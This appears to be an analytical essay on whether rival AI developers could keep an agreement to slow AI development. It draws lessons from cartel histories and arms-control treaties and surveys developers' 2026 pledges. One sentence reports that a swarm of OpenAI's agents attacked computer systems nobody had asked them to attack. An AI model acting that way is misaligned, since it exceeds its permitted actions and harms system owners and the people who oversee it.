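The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that secret price cuts make cartels inherently unstable, and many economists came to expect cartels to fail. Levenstein and Suslow checked this against studies of hundreds of cartels. Average duration ranged from 3.7 to 10 years across these studies. Many cartels collapsed within a year, but between 12 and 37 percent lasted ten years or more.

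These figures are a poor guide to a new agreement's chances, because researchers mostly study cartels that prosecutors caught or that left good records. If the authorities had a 10 percent chance each year of discovering any active cartel, they would find 10 percent of the cartels that would otherwise last one year, but 65 percent of those that would last ten. Attempts that fail immediately may leave no record. On the other hand, the best-hidden cartels are also missing, and prosecution ends some that would have continued. Levenstein and Suslow also warn that a cartel can formally continue long after it has stopped affecting prices. The records show that agreements among rivals don't always collapse quickly, but they can't show what share of attempts succeed.

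Levenstein and Suslow also compared detailed histories of 19 industries, which together had 50 periods of collusion. New competitors ended just over a third of these periods, and disputes over the terms ended about a quarter. War ended 15 percent, and legal action ended a little over 10 percent. Cheating ended only three of the 50. Studies of larger samples attribute between 24 and 59 percent of collapses to "cheating and disagreement", but that category includes both secret breaches and open quarrels over market shares.

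One reason cheating rarely destroyed cartels is that successful ones spent heavily on monitoring, so the figure doesn't imply that AI developers can do without inspections. It does suggest that inspections alone are not enough. An agreement also needs a way to deal with newcomers and to revise its limits without renegotiating everything, for instance when better algorithms make a cap on computation too loose.

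### Railway price wars

In the 1880s, a cartel called the Joint Executive Committee set freight rates on the railways running east from Chicago. Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 and found that changes in costs and demand could not explain the cartel's prices on their own, which indicated that the railways had switched between cooperating and competing. Ellison (1994) re-examined the cartel and found some support for Green and Porter's theory of price wars. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2009), in *Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee (1880-1886)*, traced the unstable periods to unexpected shocks in commodity markets, which members could mistake for cheating.

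It is less clear that the price wars held the cartel together. A cartel that kept failing and re-forming would also switch between cooperation and competition, and the economist Paul MacAvoy argued in 1965 that the railways couldn't stop one another from cheating. The Joint Executive Committee was the least stable cartel in Levenstein and Suslow's 19 histories, with periods of cooperation that averaged 1.7 years. Grain brokers learned to store their grain in Chicago until the cartel broke down again and shipping became cheap.

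Price wars can also be a form of bargaining. Levenstein (1997), in *Price Wars and the Stability of Collusion*, found that some price wars among American bromine producers resulted from poor monitoring, but that in the more severe ones, firms were trying to force the others to renegotiate. An AI developer that resumed racing might likewise be trying to negotiate a higher cap, and better inspections would not settle that dispute.

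*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011), a later study of international cartels, found that cartels that retaliated against suspected cheating were more likely to collapse. This may be partly because cartels already in trouble have more reason to retaliate. Cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand varied were less likely to break up. Duration also depended on changes in individual firms' discount rates but not on market interest rates, so a single developer desperate for money could endanger an agreement among otherwise patient ones.

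### Paying for sales above the quota

Lysine is a feed additive that helps pigs and poultry grow. In the early 1990s, its five main producers agreed on how much each could sell. For 1992, Ajinomoto's quota was 73,500 tons, Archer Daniels Midland's was 48,000 and the smallest firm's was 6,000. The companies negotiated prices privately with industrial customers, so none could see what the others sold.

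*Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) describes how the lysine producers enforced their quotas. Each company phoned or mailed its sales figures to an employee of Ajinomoto, who compiled a monthly scorecard for the cartel's quarterly meetings. A company that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from companies that had sold less. Five producers of citric acid ran almost the same system from 1991 to 1995, and also had independent Swiss auditors check the reports. At a meeting in November 1991, the citric acid producers decided that one of them, Haarmann and Reimer, had to buy 7,000 tons from Archer Daniels Midland.

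The International Steel Agreement of 1926 had already used this idea. A country that exceeded its quota paid $4 per ton into a common fund, and one that fell short received $2 per ton from it.

Such payments can replace a price war because a firm that undercuts the others has to compensate them for the sales it wins. Suppose each of five firms pays $4 for every ton it sells, split equally among the other four. A firm that takes a one-ton sale from a rival pays $4 and also loses the $1 it would have received from the rival's sale. Winning the sale therefore costs it $5 more than it would without the agreement, so all five firms set prices as if their production costs had risen by $5 a ton. In the simplest version of Harrington and Skrzypacz's model, prices rise by the same $5. Since the payments stay within the cartel, the firms together keep the whole increase.

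### What keeps the reports honest

Firms can still cheat by hiding sales, since each hidden ton saves $4. Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons of lysine from the cartel's auditors. Auditing was also unusual. Harrington and Skrzypacz know of no American domestic cartel that used an outside auditor, so they ask what could make firms report their sales honestly when nobody checks.

If everyone knew the total demand for lysine, a firm that hid sales would make the reported total fall short, and the other firms would know that somebody had lied, but not who. But demand varies unpredictably, so a low total may only mean that demand was low. In the model, the cartel becomes more likely to collapse the further the reported total falls below the highest possible demand, which discourages firms from hiding sales. It may also collapse if the total exceeds that maximum, so no firm gains by exaggerating its sales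 to prevent a collapse.

This threat has a cost even when every firm is honest. Write *z* for the payment per ton, *n* for the number of firms, μ for average demand and *M* for the highest possible demand. To deter a firm from hiding one ton, the hidden ton must raise its expected loss from a collapse by at least *z*. Honest reports fall short of the maximum by *M* − μ tons on average, so each firm bears an expected loss of at least *z*(*M* − μ) per period. The higher price earns each firm *z*μ/(*n* − 1) per period. The cartel is worth having only if the second amount is larger, which means that

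μ/(*M* − μ) > *n* − 1

| Firms | Highest demand must exceed the average by less than |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 5 | 25% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

Only unexpected variation counts, because firms can allow for seasons and steady growth. Five patient firms that sell a routine ingredient could easily meet the condition, but a thousand firms almost certainly could not. The payments are targeted, but the threat that keeps firms reporting honestly is collective punishment. As the cartel grows, each firm's share of the profits shrinks, but it still bears the whole risk of a collapse. Harrington and Skrzypacz think other schemes might work where this one fails, and that independent information about sales could make collusion more effective.

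AI developers' reports could be easier to check than a cartel's. If developers reported how many advanced chips they held, inspectors could compare the total with the chip makers' sales records, so unexplained gaps would be small. Compensation would work less well. A firm that has sold too much lysine can largely undo the harm by buying the same amount from its rivals, but buying chips wouldn't undo the training of a forbidden model.

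Zhou tested whether cartels with this kind of reporting and compensation last longer, using 135 cartels that the European Commission had discovered since 1980. A simple comparison showed no significant link, but firms may adopt the scheme because they already expect trouble, which would hide its benefit. Zhou adjusted for this by using differences in the members' languages to predict which cartels would adopt the scheme, and the results were then consistent with longer survival. The adjustment is reliable only if language affects survival in no other way. That is doubtful, because firms without a common language may also find it harder to settle disputes.

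### How sugar refiners judged suspected cheats

In December 1927, fourteen firms with nearly all of America's cane sugar refining capacity founded the Sugar Institute. They agreed to announce their prices openly and treat all customers alike, so that secret discounts would be easier to notice. For example, they banned quantity discounts and required members to report every sale of damaged sugar, because a refiner could label good sugar as damaged to sell it cheaply. The agreement included no quotas or compensation payments.

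The refiners gave up some efficiency to make cheating visible. When large buyers in Buffalo asked for delivery by barge, the Institute refused because barge rates could conceal a discount. AI developers might similarly have to accept less convenient hardware or data centres so that inspectors could see what they were doing.

The refiners met every week, and David Genesove and Wallace Mullin studied a participant's notes on the meetings. In their 2001 account, which Levenstein and Suslow draw on, the Institute acted as a court where an accused firm could prove its innocence. In one case, an investigator produced an invoice that seemed to show a refiner selling to a banned broker, but the invoice reflected only the refiner's bookkeeping. The refiners could investigate this suspicious signal first, whereas firms in Green and Porter's model would have had to respond to it.

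When a firm cheated, the others usually did no more than match the breach. If one refiner gave customers extra time to take delivery, its rivals might do the same, but they would not start a general price war. The refiners put up with some cheating to avoid punishing innocent firms. In the South, however, cheating was so widespread that one refiner threatened to ask for the whole code to be suspended there.

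The Institute lasted until 1936, when the Supreme Court ruled most of its practices illegal. It had raised the refiners' profit margins, but it couldn't control outsiders. Imported refined sugar rose from less than half a percent of American consumption to 6 percent in the Institute's first year and almost 15 percent by 1933.

### From a handful of firms to thousands

When firms share a market of fixed size, each additional member should make a cartel harder to sustain. The historical evidence for this is weak. In Richard Posner's study of American cases, 52 percent of the 79 cartels with ten or fewer firms lasted at least six years, compared with 64 percent of the 28 larger cartels. That difference could easily be due to chance. A southern railway cartel with 15 members kept its agreements for an average of 5 years, about three times as long as the Joint Executive Committee, which had three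 or four members, perhaps because the southern lines competed less directly.

Because of how researchers find cartels, the data may understate how much a large membership harms a cartel. Levenstein and Suslow suggest that large cartels are more likely to be caught, and that very small groups of firms may be able to collude without an explicit agreement, in which case they never enter the data. Successful collusion also keeps weak firms in business, so a large membership can be a result of success. Market share has a more consistent effect than the number of members. Three studies found that cartels lasted longer when their members controlled more of the market.

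Size changes how cartels organise themselves. Of the international cartels that prosecutors caught in the 1990s, every one with more than about six firms relied on a trade association or a government. Swedish brewers failed for about a decade to form a lasting cartel, then set one up in 1894 with better controls. A stronger association helped them start another in 1906, which lasted 50 years. The number of participating brewers ranged from 23 to 193 over the whole period. AI developers might also need several attempts to build a working agreement, and they could run out of time.

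An association does not guarantee a cartel's success. A cartel of 550 to 780 American brewers lasted nine years from 1933 but had price wars every year. Levenstein and Suslow think political pressure to keep alcohol expensive may have pushed the cartel's prices too high.

Government support can greatly strengthen a cartel. Japanese export cartels, which had the state's active help, lasted ten years on average, longer than the cartels in any of the other large samples. Enforcement goes further in the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, which has more than 7,000 members. Sugaya and Wolitzky report that it accounts for over 90 percent of Canadian production, and that producers who break its rules can have their sugar shacks searched and ultimately lose their farms, which gives them reason to comply even if they don't fear a price war.

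The five lysine producers were few enough to run their cartel with phone calls, a scorecard and purchases from one another. The syrup federation needs legal powers that no group of companies can give itself.

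## Treaties with many parties

Quebec's syrup federation can use Canadian law against a producer who cheats, but no higher authority can force a government to comply in the same way. Even so, nearly every country has joined four treaties that limit what its factories and laboratories may make. The treaties differ widely in how members learn of breaches and respond to them. The counts of capable countries below are rough.

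| Treaty | Parties | Able to commit a large breach | How breaches come to light | Response to the best-known breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | 198 | The few with factories that can make the banned gases | National reports, measurements of the air | Publicity, then a crackdown by China |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 191 | About a dozen that can make bomb material | Inspections, foreign intelligence | Sanctions and military force |
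| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 193 | Eight declared stockpiles, and dozens more have the industry | Inspections of declared sites, investigations of attacks | Loss of voting rights, air strikes |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Nearly 190 | Dozens with advanced laboratories | Accidents and defectors, as there are no inspections | Accusations, and talks that failed |

### A gas that few companies made

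CFCs are gases that damage the ozone layer. People worldwide once used them in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, but a small number of chemical companies made them. DuPont supplied about a quarter of the market in the 1980s. The Montreal Protocol limits production and trade, so governments had to monitor some factories rather than every product that used CFCs.

The Protocol also bars members from trading CFCs with non-members. Once the main producers had joined, a country that stayed out would have lost most of its suppliers and customers. In Barrett's coalition model, this kind of penalty makes every country join. Poorer members got ten extra years to comply, and since 1991 richer members have paid several billion dollars towards poorer members' cost of complying.

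However, the temptation to cheat was unusually small. Substitutes proved affordable, and an American government study from the time found that the United States would gain far more than it spent by giving up CFCs, even if no other country did. AI developers may not believe that they would benefit from restraining themselves alone.

The best-known breach involved CFC-11, a gas used to make foam. Global emissions rose from 2012 to 2017, possibly because of unreported production after a worldwide ban took effect in 2010 (NOAA, 2021). At first the measurements showed only that somebody was probably making the gas, much as a low price in Green and Porter's cartel might mean that some firm had overproduced. The members didn't respond by resuming CFC production themselves. Scientists compared readings from stations in South Korea and Japan and traced at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to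 the area around two Chinese provinces (Inside Climate News, *Scientists Track a Banned Climate Pollutant's Mysterious Rise to East China*).

CFC-11 emissions began to fall shortly after scientists made the problem public in 2018, according to NRDC's *Emissions of Ozone-Destroying CFC-11 Back on Decline (Pt. I)*. By 2019, emissions from eastern China had returned to their pre-2013 level. But they had accounted for only part of the global rise, and an international team is now extending the measurements to other regions, according to Empa's *International team to tackle atmospheric pollution*.

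The shared signal was therefore useful even though it identified nobody, because it prompted a search for the source before anyone imposed a penalty. It was also slow, with six years passing between the start of the rise and its publication, and a much smaller breach might never have shown up in the global average. That delay was acceptable for the ozone layer, but it would be too long for an agreement on AI if a secret training run might be decisive within months.

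### Nuclear inspections before and after Iraq

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five of its parties keep nuclear weapons and forbids the others to acquire them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that the parties without nuclear weapons aren't diverting nuclear material to bombs.

Until the 1990s, countries declared to the IAEA what nuclear material they had and where, and inspectors mostly checked that these declarations were accurate. Iraq passed these checks while running a secret weapons programme, part of it at a research centre that the inspectors regularly visited. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) reports that Iraq came very close to acquiring nuclear weapons before the 1991 Gulf War, and that American intelligence had also underestimated its progress. After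 Iraq's defeat, UN inspectors received sweeping powers to search the country, but Iraq still hid parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological one for several more years. The inspectors learned of them only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

The IAEA responded by looking for what countries had left off their lists. In 1992 its board reaffirmed that inspectors could demand access to undeclared sites. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, under which a country reports more of its nuclear activities and lets inspectors visit more places at short notice. Joining the protocol is voluntary, and 144 states had joined by June 2025 (IAEA, 2025).

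In 2024 the IAEA applied its inspection system in 190 states, with more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites. Because it reaches a separate finding on each state, it can produce more information as membership grows, but the findings vary in strength. For 2025, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 states. It was still working towards that conclusion for 63 others that had accepted the Additional Protocol, and could draw no conclusion for some states with outdated agreements.

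Governments have responded to breaches of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by punishing the violators while staying in the treaty themselves. They imposed sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea, and some attacked Iraq and Iran. The treaty has survived several breaches, but it would have collapsed long ago if the first breach had ended it. The penalties failed to stop North Korea, which left the treaty in 2003 and has since tested six bombs.

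A large membership makes the rules harder to update. The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) meet every five years to review it, and any of them can block a joint statement. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that in May 2026 they failed to agree on one for the third time in a row. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes the failure largely to one sentence, which stated that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran, and Iran would not accept it. The treaty's legal obligations remain in force, but an AI agreement that let any party block changes might be unable to revise its limits.

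### What Syria left undeclared

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons for all its members, including the great powers. Eight members declared stockpiles, and all eight had destroyed them by 2023. Many more countries have a chemical industry that could make such weapons, so the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) also inspects ordinary factories. Each year it visits about 240 of the roughly 5,000 factories subject to inspection. That is close to the 5 percent audit rate in the earlier theoretical example, although the OPCW visits the most dangerous sites more often.

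These audits cover only the sites that countries declare. After a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in 2013, Syria joined the treaty to avert air strikes and agreed to hand over its chemical weapons. The OPCW (2026) has verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared, and the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014 have also been destroyed. But Syria had not declared everything, and its air force kept using chemical weapons. The OPCW has been investigating the gaps in the declaration since 2014.

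The United States and its allies bombed Syrian targets in response to chemical attacks, and in 2021 the OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights, which it had never done to any member. Neither measure led the government to reveal its hidden stocks, which were disclosed only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in 2024. The new government has been willing to destroy them, and the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, according to Newsday (2026). L'Orient Today (2026) reports that the destruction has since begun, and that Syria's UN envoy called it the first on Syrian soil in over a decade.

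Russia's case is similar. In 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Less than six months later, somebody used a Russian-developed nerve agent against a former spy in England, and Britain held the Russian state responsible. An inspectorate can therefore check every item on a country's list and still miss a small undeclared stock. AI inspectors who visited only registered data centres could likewise miss unregistered ones.

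### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has almost as many members as the other three treaties but no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Western governments learned the programme's scale only when one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

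The United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of a breach but imposed no serious penalty. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that this is normal because American governments value the negotiating process and avoid confronting opponents who break agreements. In 1992 Russia agreed to let British and American experts visit its sites, but the visits broke down within a few years and never covered the military laboratories.

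Members of the Biological Weapons Convention came close to adding inspections in 2001, but the United States rejected the draft rules. They began discussing verification again in 2022. A working group failed to finish its report in December 2025 (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025). By August 2026 it had agreed on most of the text (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026), but delegates were still negotiating what future talks on verification should cover. Their next session begins on 7 December. Even if it succeeds, inspections will be years away.

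Nobody tried to police the treaty's members, so the Soviet breach is not evidence that a large group is hard to police. The Soviet Union was also one of the most powerful members, and the United States had reason to suspect it. A treaty between those two countries alone, also without inspections, would probably have failed in the same way.

### Why states refuse inspections

Coe and Vaynman argue that the main obstacle to arms control is what they call the trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections have to show a state's rivals that it is complying, without revealing so much else that a rival would rather attack or build up its own weapons than keep the agreement.

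A simplified version of their model shows how the two requirements can conflict. Suppose a state gains 3 from a secret breach and loses 10 if caught. Inspectors must catch at least 30 percent of breaches to deter it. But inspections also reveal the state's secrets to its rival. Suppose the rival values peace at 2 more than an attack if it learns no secrets, and each 10 percentage points of detection makes an attack worth 0.5 more to it. The rival will attack if the detection rate exceeds 40 percent, so any rate between 30 and 40 percent can support an agreement. If the inspections reveal twice as much, the limit falls to 20 percent, and no detection rate can support an agreement.

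Without this trade-off, the two states in the model could always reach an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat. With good enough inspections, a state that cheated would do no better than if there were no agreement, because its rival would see the breach and respond as it would have without one. If both complied, they would save the cost of the arms race.

Iraq shows how the conflict between inspection and security can end in war. It had given up its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and at the agency that guarded Saddam. Inspectors needed access to that agency because it had also hidden the weapons programmes. Iraq had reason to fear giving them access, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam. American officials took the obstruction as evidence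 of hidden weapons. Their intelligence agencies found little direct evidence but weren't reassured, because Iraq had concealed so much before. The United States invaded in 2003, in effect responding to a false alarm.

Iran now gives similar reasons for refusing inspections. The United States and Israel bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and inspectors have not returned to those sites since (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran told the IAEA that normal inspections would be "inconsistent with Iran's essential security considerations" (IAEA, 2026). In November it refused to discuss such inspections while under threat of attack, and demanded that information about its programme not be "disclosed, misused or exploited" (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). A government hiding a bomb would say the same,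 so outsiders can learn little about Iran's intentions from the refusal.

Some agreements avoid the trade-off by limiting things that rivals can see for themselves. In the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, since nobody can build one unnoticed. They failed to limit aircraft, partly because a factory could switch from civilian to military planes. Satellites later let rivals count missile silos. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American negotiators devised a sensor for one factory gate to detect banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones.

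### Whether more parties make the trade-off worse

Coe and Vaynman's model has only two states, so it can't show how the number of parties affects the trade-off. That effect depends largely on who sees the inspectors' findings. Suppose every other member can read the full reports on a state, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of using them against that state. The chance that at least one does so is 2 percent with one other member, 17 percent with nine and 86 percent with ninety-nine. If an inspectorate keeps the details to itself and publishes only whether the state complied, the number of members doesn't affect this risk.

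Coe and Vaynman suggest using a third party in this way, but warn that states may doubt its impartiality or fear that an enemy will infiltrate it, as happened in Iraq. A larger membership could add to that fear, because more governments would have a motive to place spies among the inspectors. Some members are also more likely to be enemies of each other, since ten members form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. But a quarrel between two of a hundred members would not necessarily stop the other 98 from accepting inspections.

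Historically, the trade-off between inspection and secrecy has had no clear relationship with the number of parties. It blocked inspections between two superpowers for most of the Cold War, while 138 states now accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol alongside its standard inspections. The severity of the trade-off seems to depend more on whether a state has a dangerous enemy and on what secrets lie near the things being inspected. The Protocol's wide acceptance is only weak evidence about a large group of rivals, because most of those states have no weapons programme to protect and no enemy likely to bomb them. Competing AI developers would have more to lose, since an inspector who examined a training run might learn how to copy the model.

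### Scarce materials and capable states

Most members of the nuclear treaty could not build a bomb soon if they tried, so the treaty does less than is often claimed to show that almost the whole world can agree to hold back. The hardest step is obtaining highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and weapon designers usually want more than 90 percent. Friess, Kütt and colleagues (2025), in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, estimate that the world has about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, of which Russia and the United States hold 94 percent.

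Governments try to keep the means of producing nuclear bomb material scarce. Suppliers restrict exports of enrichment technology and of the equipment for extracting plutonium from used fuel. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation recommends encouraging countries to buy reactor fuel abroad instead of making their own. South Korea has a large nuclear industry but no enrichment or reprocessing plants, and PIR Center's *Nuclear Newcomers Club* identifies the lack of bomb material as the main obstacle the country would face if it ever wanted a weapon. Many proposals for AI agreements would similarly rely on controlling access to advanced chips.

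Inspectors have much less to do when few members are able to breach the treaty, because they mainly have to watch those members. Their success with about a dozen capable members is weak evidence that they would succeed with 190.

For decades, some countries capable of building nuclear weapons have kept their promise not to. Japan has 8.7 tonnes of separated plutonium on its own territory, enough for about a thousand bombs by the IAEA's usual measure of 8 kilograms each, and has built none. Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil can all enrich uranium and have also kept their promise. Several of these countries had reasons besides the promise to hold back, such as American protection.

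None of the four treaties has a hundred equally capable and equally tempted members. The biological treaty comes closest, because advanced laboratories are widespread and germs can multiply from a tiny sample, leaving no scarce input to control. But it also has the weakest monitoring of the four, so its failure doesn't show whether good inspections would have worked among so many capable states.

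Controlling a scarce input is also a weaker safeguard when a violator needs only a small amount of it. Before the 2025 attacks, Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, which the IAEA's director said could be enough for up to ten bombs. That is less than 0.05 percent of the world's highly enriched uranium. The IAEA tracked this stock closely until the bombing began, but inspectors can no longer account for it.

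Control over supply can also weaken for political reasons. Russia has more than 40 percent of the world's enrichment capacity, and the United States will ban imports of Russian enriched uranium from 2028. RSIS (2026) reports that some countries are considering building their own enrichment plants in case supplies fail. If they do, more of the treaty's members could be able to break it, even if no new countries join.

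## AI developers in 2026: their number, their promises and what can be observed

The monitors of an AI agreement would mainly have to watch the companies that could break it. In late 2026 there might be three such companies, about ten, or several thousand, depending on what the agreement limits.

### Who could break an agreement

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest models that the public can use. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* puts only OpenAI and Anthropic in the lead, and describes the contest between them as "too close to call". Both companies also have better models that they haven't released, so rankings of public models are always somewhat out of date. Anthropic's best released model scores 179.4 and its best internal one 186.3 on a capability index that the company compiles from many benchmarks, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*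 (2026), a Chinese report on figures that Anthropic published in December.

A second group, which trails by some months, includes Meta and xAI in the United States and Moonshot and Alibaba in China. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. A seven-month lag now means a bigger gap in ability than it used to. Anthropic's internal model from November scored 10.5 points more on the index than the one from August, a gain of 3.5 points a month. At that rate, a developer seven months behind trails by about 25 points, nearly the difference between OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, and its current GPT-6.2 Astra.

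Some of these developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and modify them. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) reports that a month later it led the open-weight models on an independent index. Thousands of firms and laboratories that could never train such a model can adapt one. The Record reported in November that the chairs of two US House committees had named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the American companies using Chinese models of this kind. An agreement could ignore these users if it limited only new frontier training, but would have to reach all of them if it limited what people do with published weights.

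The first two groups are small because training takes so many chips. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates, in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that a training run of 10²⁷ operations needs at least 200,000 chips, so a run of 10²⁶ would need about 20,000. Better algorithms keep reducing the number needed to train an equally capable model. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that efficiency grows about sixfold a year, towards the low end of the range Barnett cites. At that rate, a model that takes 20,000 chips to train would take fewer than 600 two years later. The second group could therefore grow quickly, although the most advanced models would keep improving too.

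Even collective punishment, the method least suited to large groups, can work among ten members, so the number of frontier developers is not yet an obstacle in itself.

### What the developers have promised

The July petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), lists 1,171 employees of AI companies as signatories, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan. They want the American government to back work between countries on tools that could control how fast automated AI development goes. None of them promised to slow down, and according to the petition, every company is under intense pressure not to do so alone. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the petition "helps establish common knowledge" that developers may need to coordinate. Such knowledge has some value because a developer's willingness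 to hold back depends on what it expects from the others, but a developer can know that its rivals want an agreement and still doubt that they would keep it.

In a September essay, Amodei said he wanted to slow down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on common limits, and democratic governments would then seek an arrangement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step, the only one a company can take alone. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination between companies raise legal difficulties and would need government support.

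On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page text that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). The White House was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The accord sets no limit on how fast or how far anyone may develop AI, so it doesn't restrain development. Even if it did, the Chinese developers would be holdouts, since all six signatories are American.

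The White House also took steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026) applauds this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline could help with the problem of private monitoring. A government whose spies report something alarming can ask about it before retaliating, although the other side may lie.

Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web reported that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

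At the end of November, Amodei's second essay outlined a possible American law. It would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still thought a halt was "both infeasible and undesirable". 机器之心 reports that Anthropic would also delay the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

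| Date in 2026 | Step | Who took it | Effect on the pace of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Petition | 1,171 employees | None, since it asks for tools that could slow development later |
| September | Embedded evaluators | Anthropic | None directly, but limits become easier to check |
| September | Incident hotline | United States and China | None |
| 29 September | White House accord | Five developers and Nvidia | None |
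| 9 November | Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | None |
| 30 November | Training delay | Anthropic | At least six weeks for one company's next model |

None of these steps creates a legal duty to slow down. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose safety obligations on developers but do not regulate the pace of development.

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the accord as complete and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, but Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Basu is more critical and summarizes the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

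Anthropic's history gives some reason to doubt promises that a company can rewrite. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute describes the company's responsible scaling policy as a pledge to stop building AI tools if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. Anthropic later weakened the pledge, and the headline of AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* attributes the change to competition. Sceptics of voluntary restraint would expect competition to have this effect.

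Amodei argues that competition can also push companies toward safety. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices persuaded them to join. Amodei writes that once a few recruits have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This rewards companies for safety practices without requiring any agreement among them, and it could work for practices that are visible and easy to adopt. It is less likely to persuade a company to give up months of progress, and the only evidence for the effect is Amodei's account.

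### Pretraining loss as a shared signal

A common limit needs something that every developer can measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed pretraining loss. Developers build a model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as coding and mathematics, and the training process reinforces whatever worked. Pretraining loss measures only the first stage. If the model gives a probability *P* to the piece of text that actually comes next, its loss on that piece is

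−ln *P*

Developers average the loss over text that the model has not seen. A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of 40 percent has a loss of 0.92, and one that gives it 50 percent has a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so it is 2.5 for the first model and 2 for the second.

Under the proposal, developers would promise not to go below a given loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet an agreed milestone. Loss is a useful measure because it sums up general ability in one number, keeps falling after models have mastered the usual tests, and is available before reinforcement learning starts. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures even though this helped its competitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hoped the field could agree to "common limits", according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares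 Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

Those figures also show how quickly a limit could become pressing. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November has 0.732. An improvement of that size would have taken 16 months at the old rate, but takes about ten weeks at the new one. (Mowshowitz mentions a concern of Toby Ord's that the way OpenAI measured loss may have exaggerated the change, and notes that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text.)

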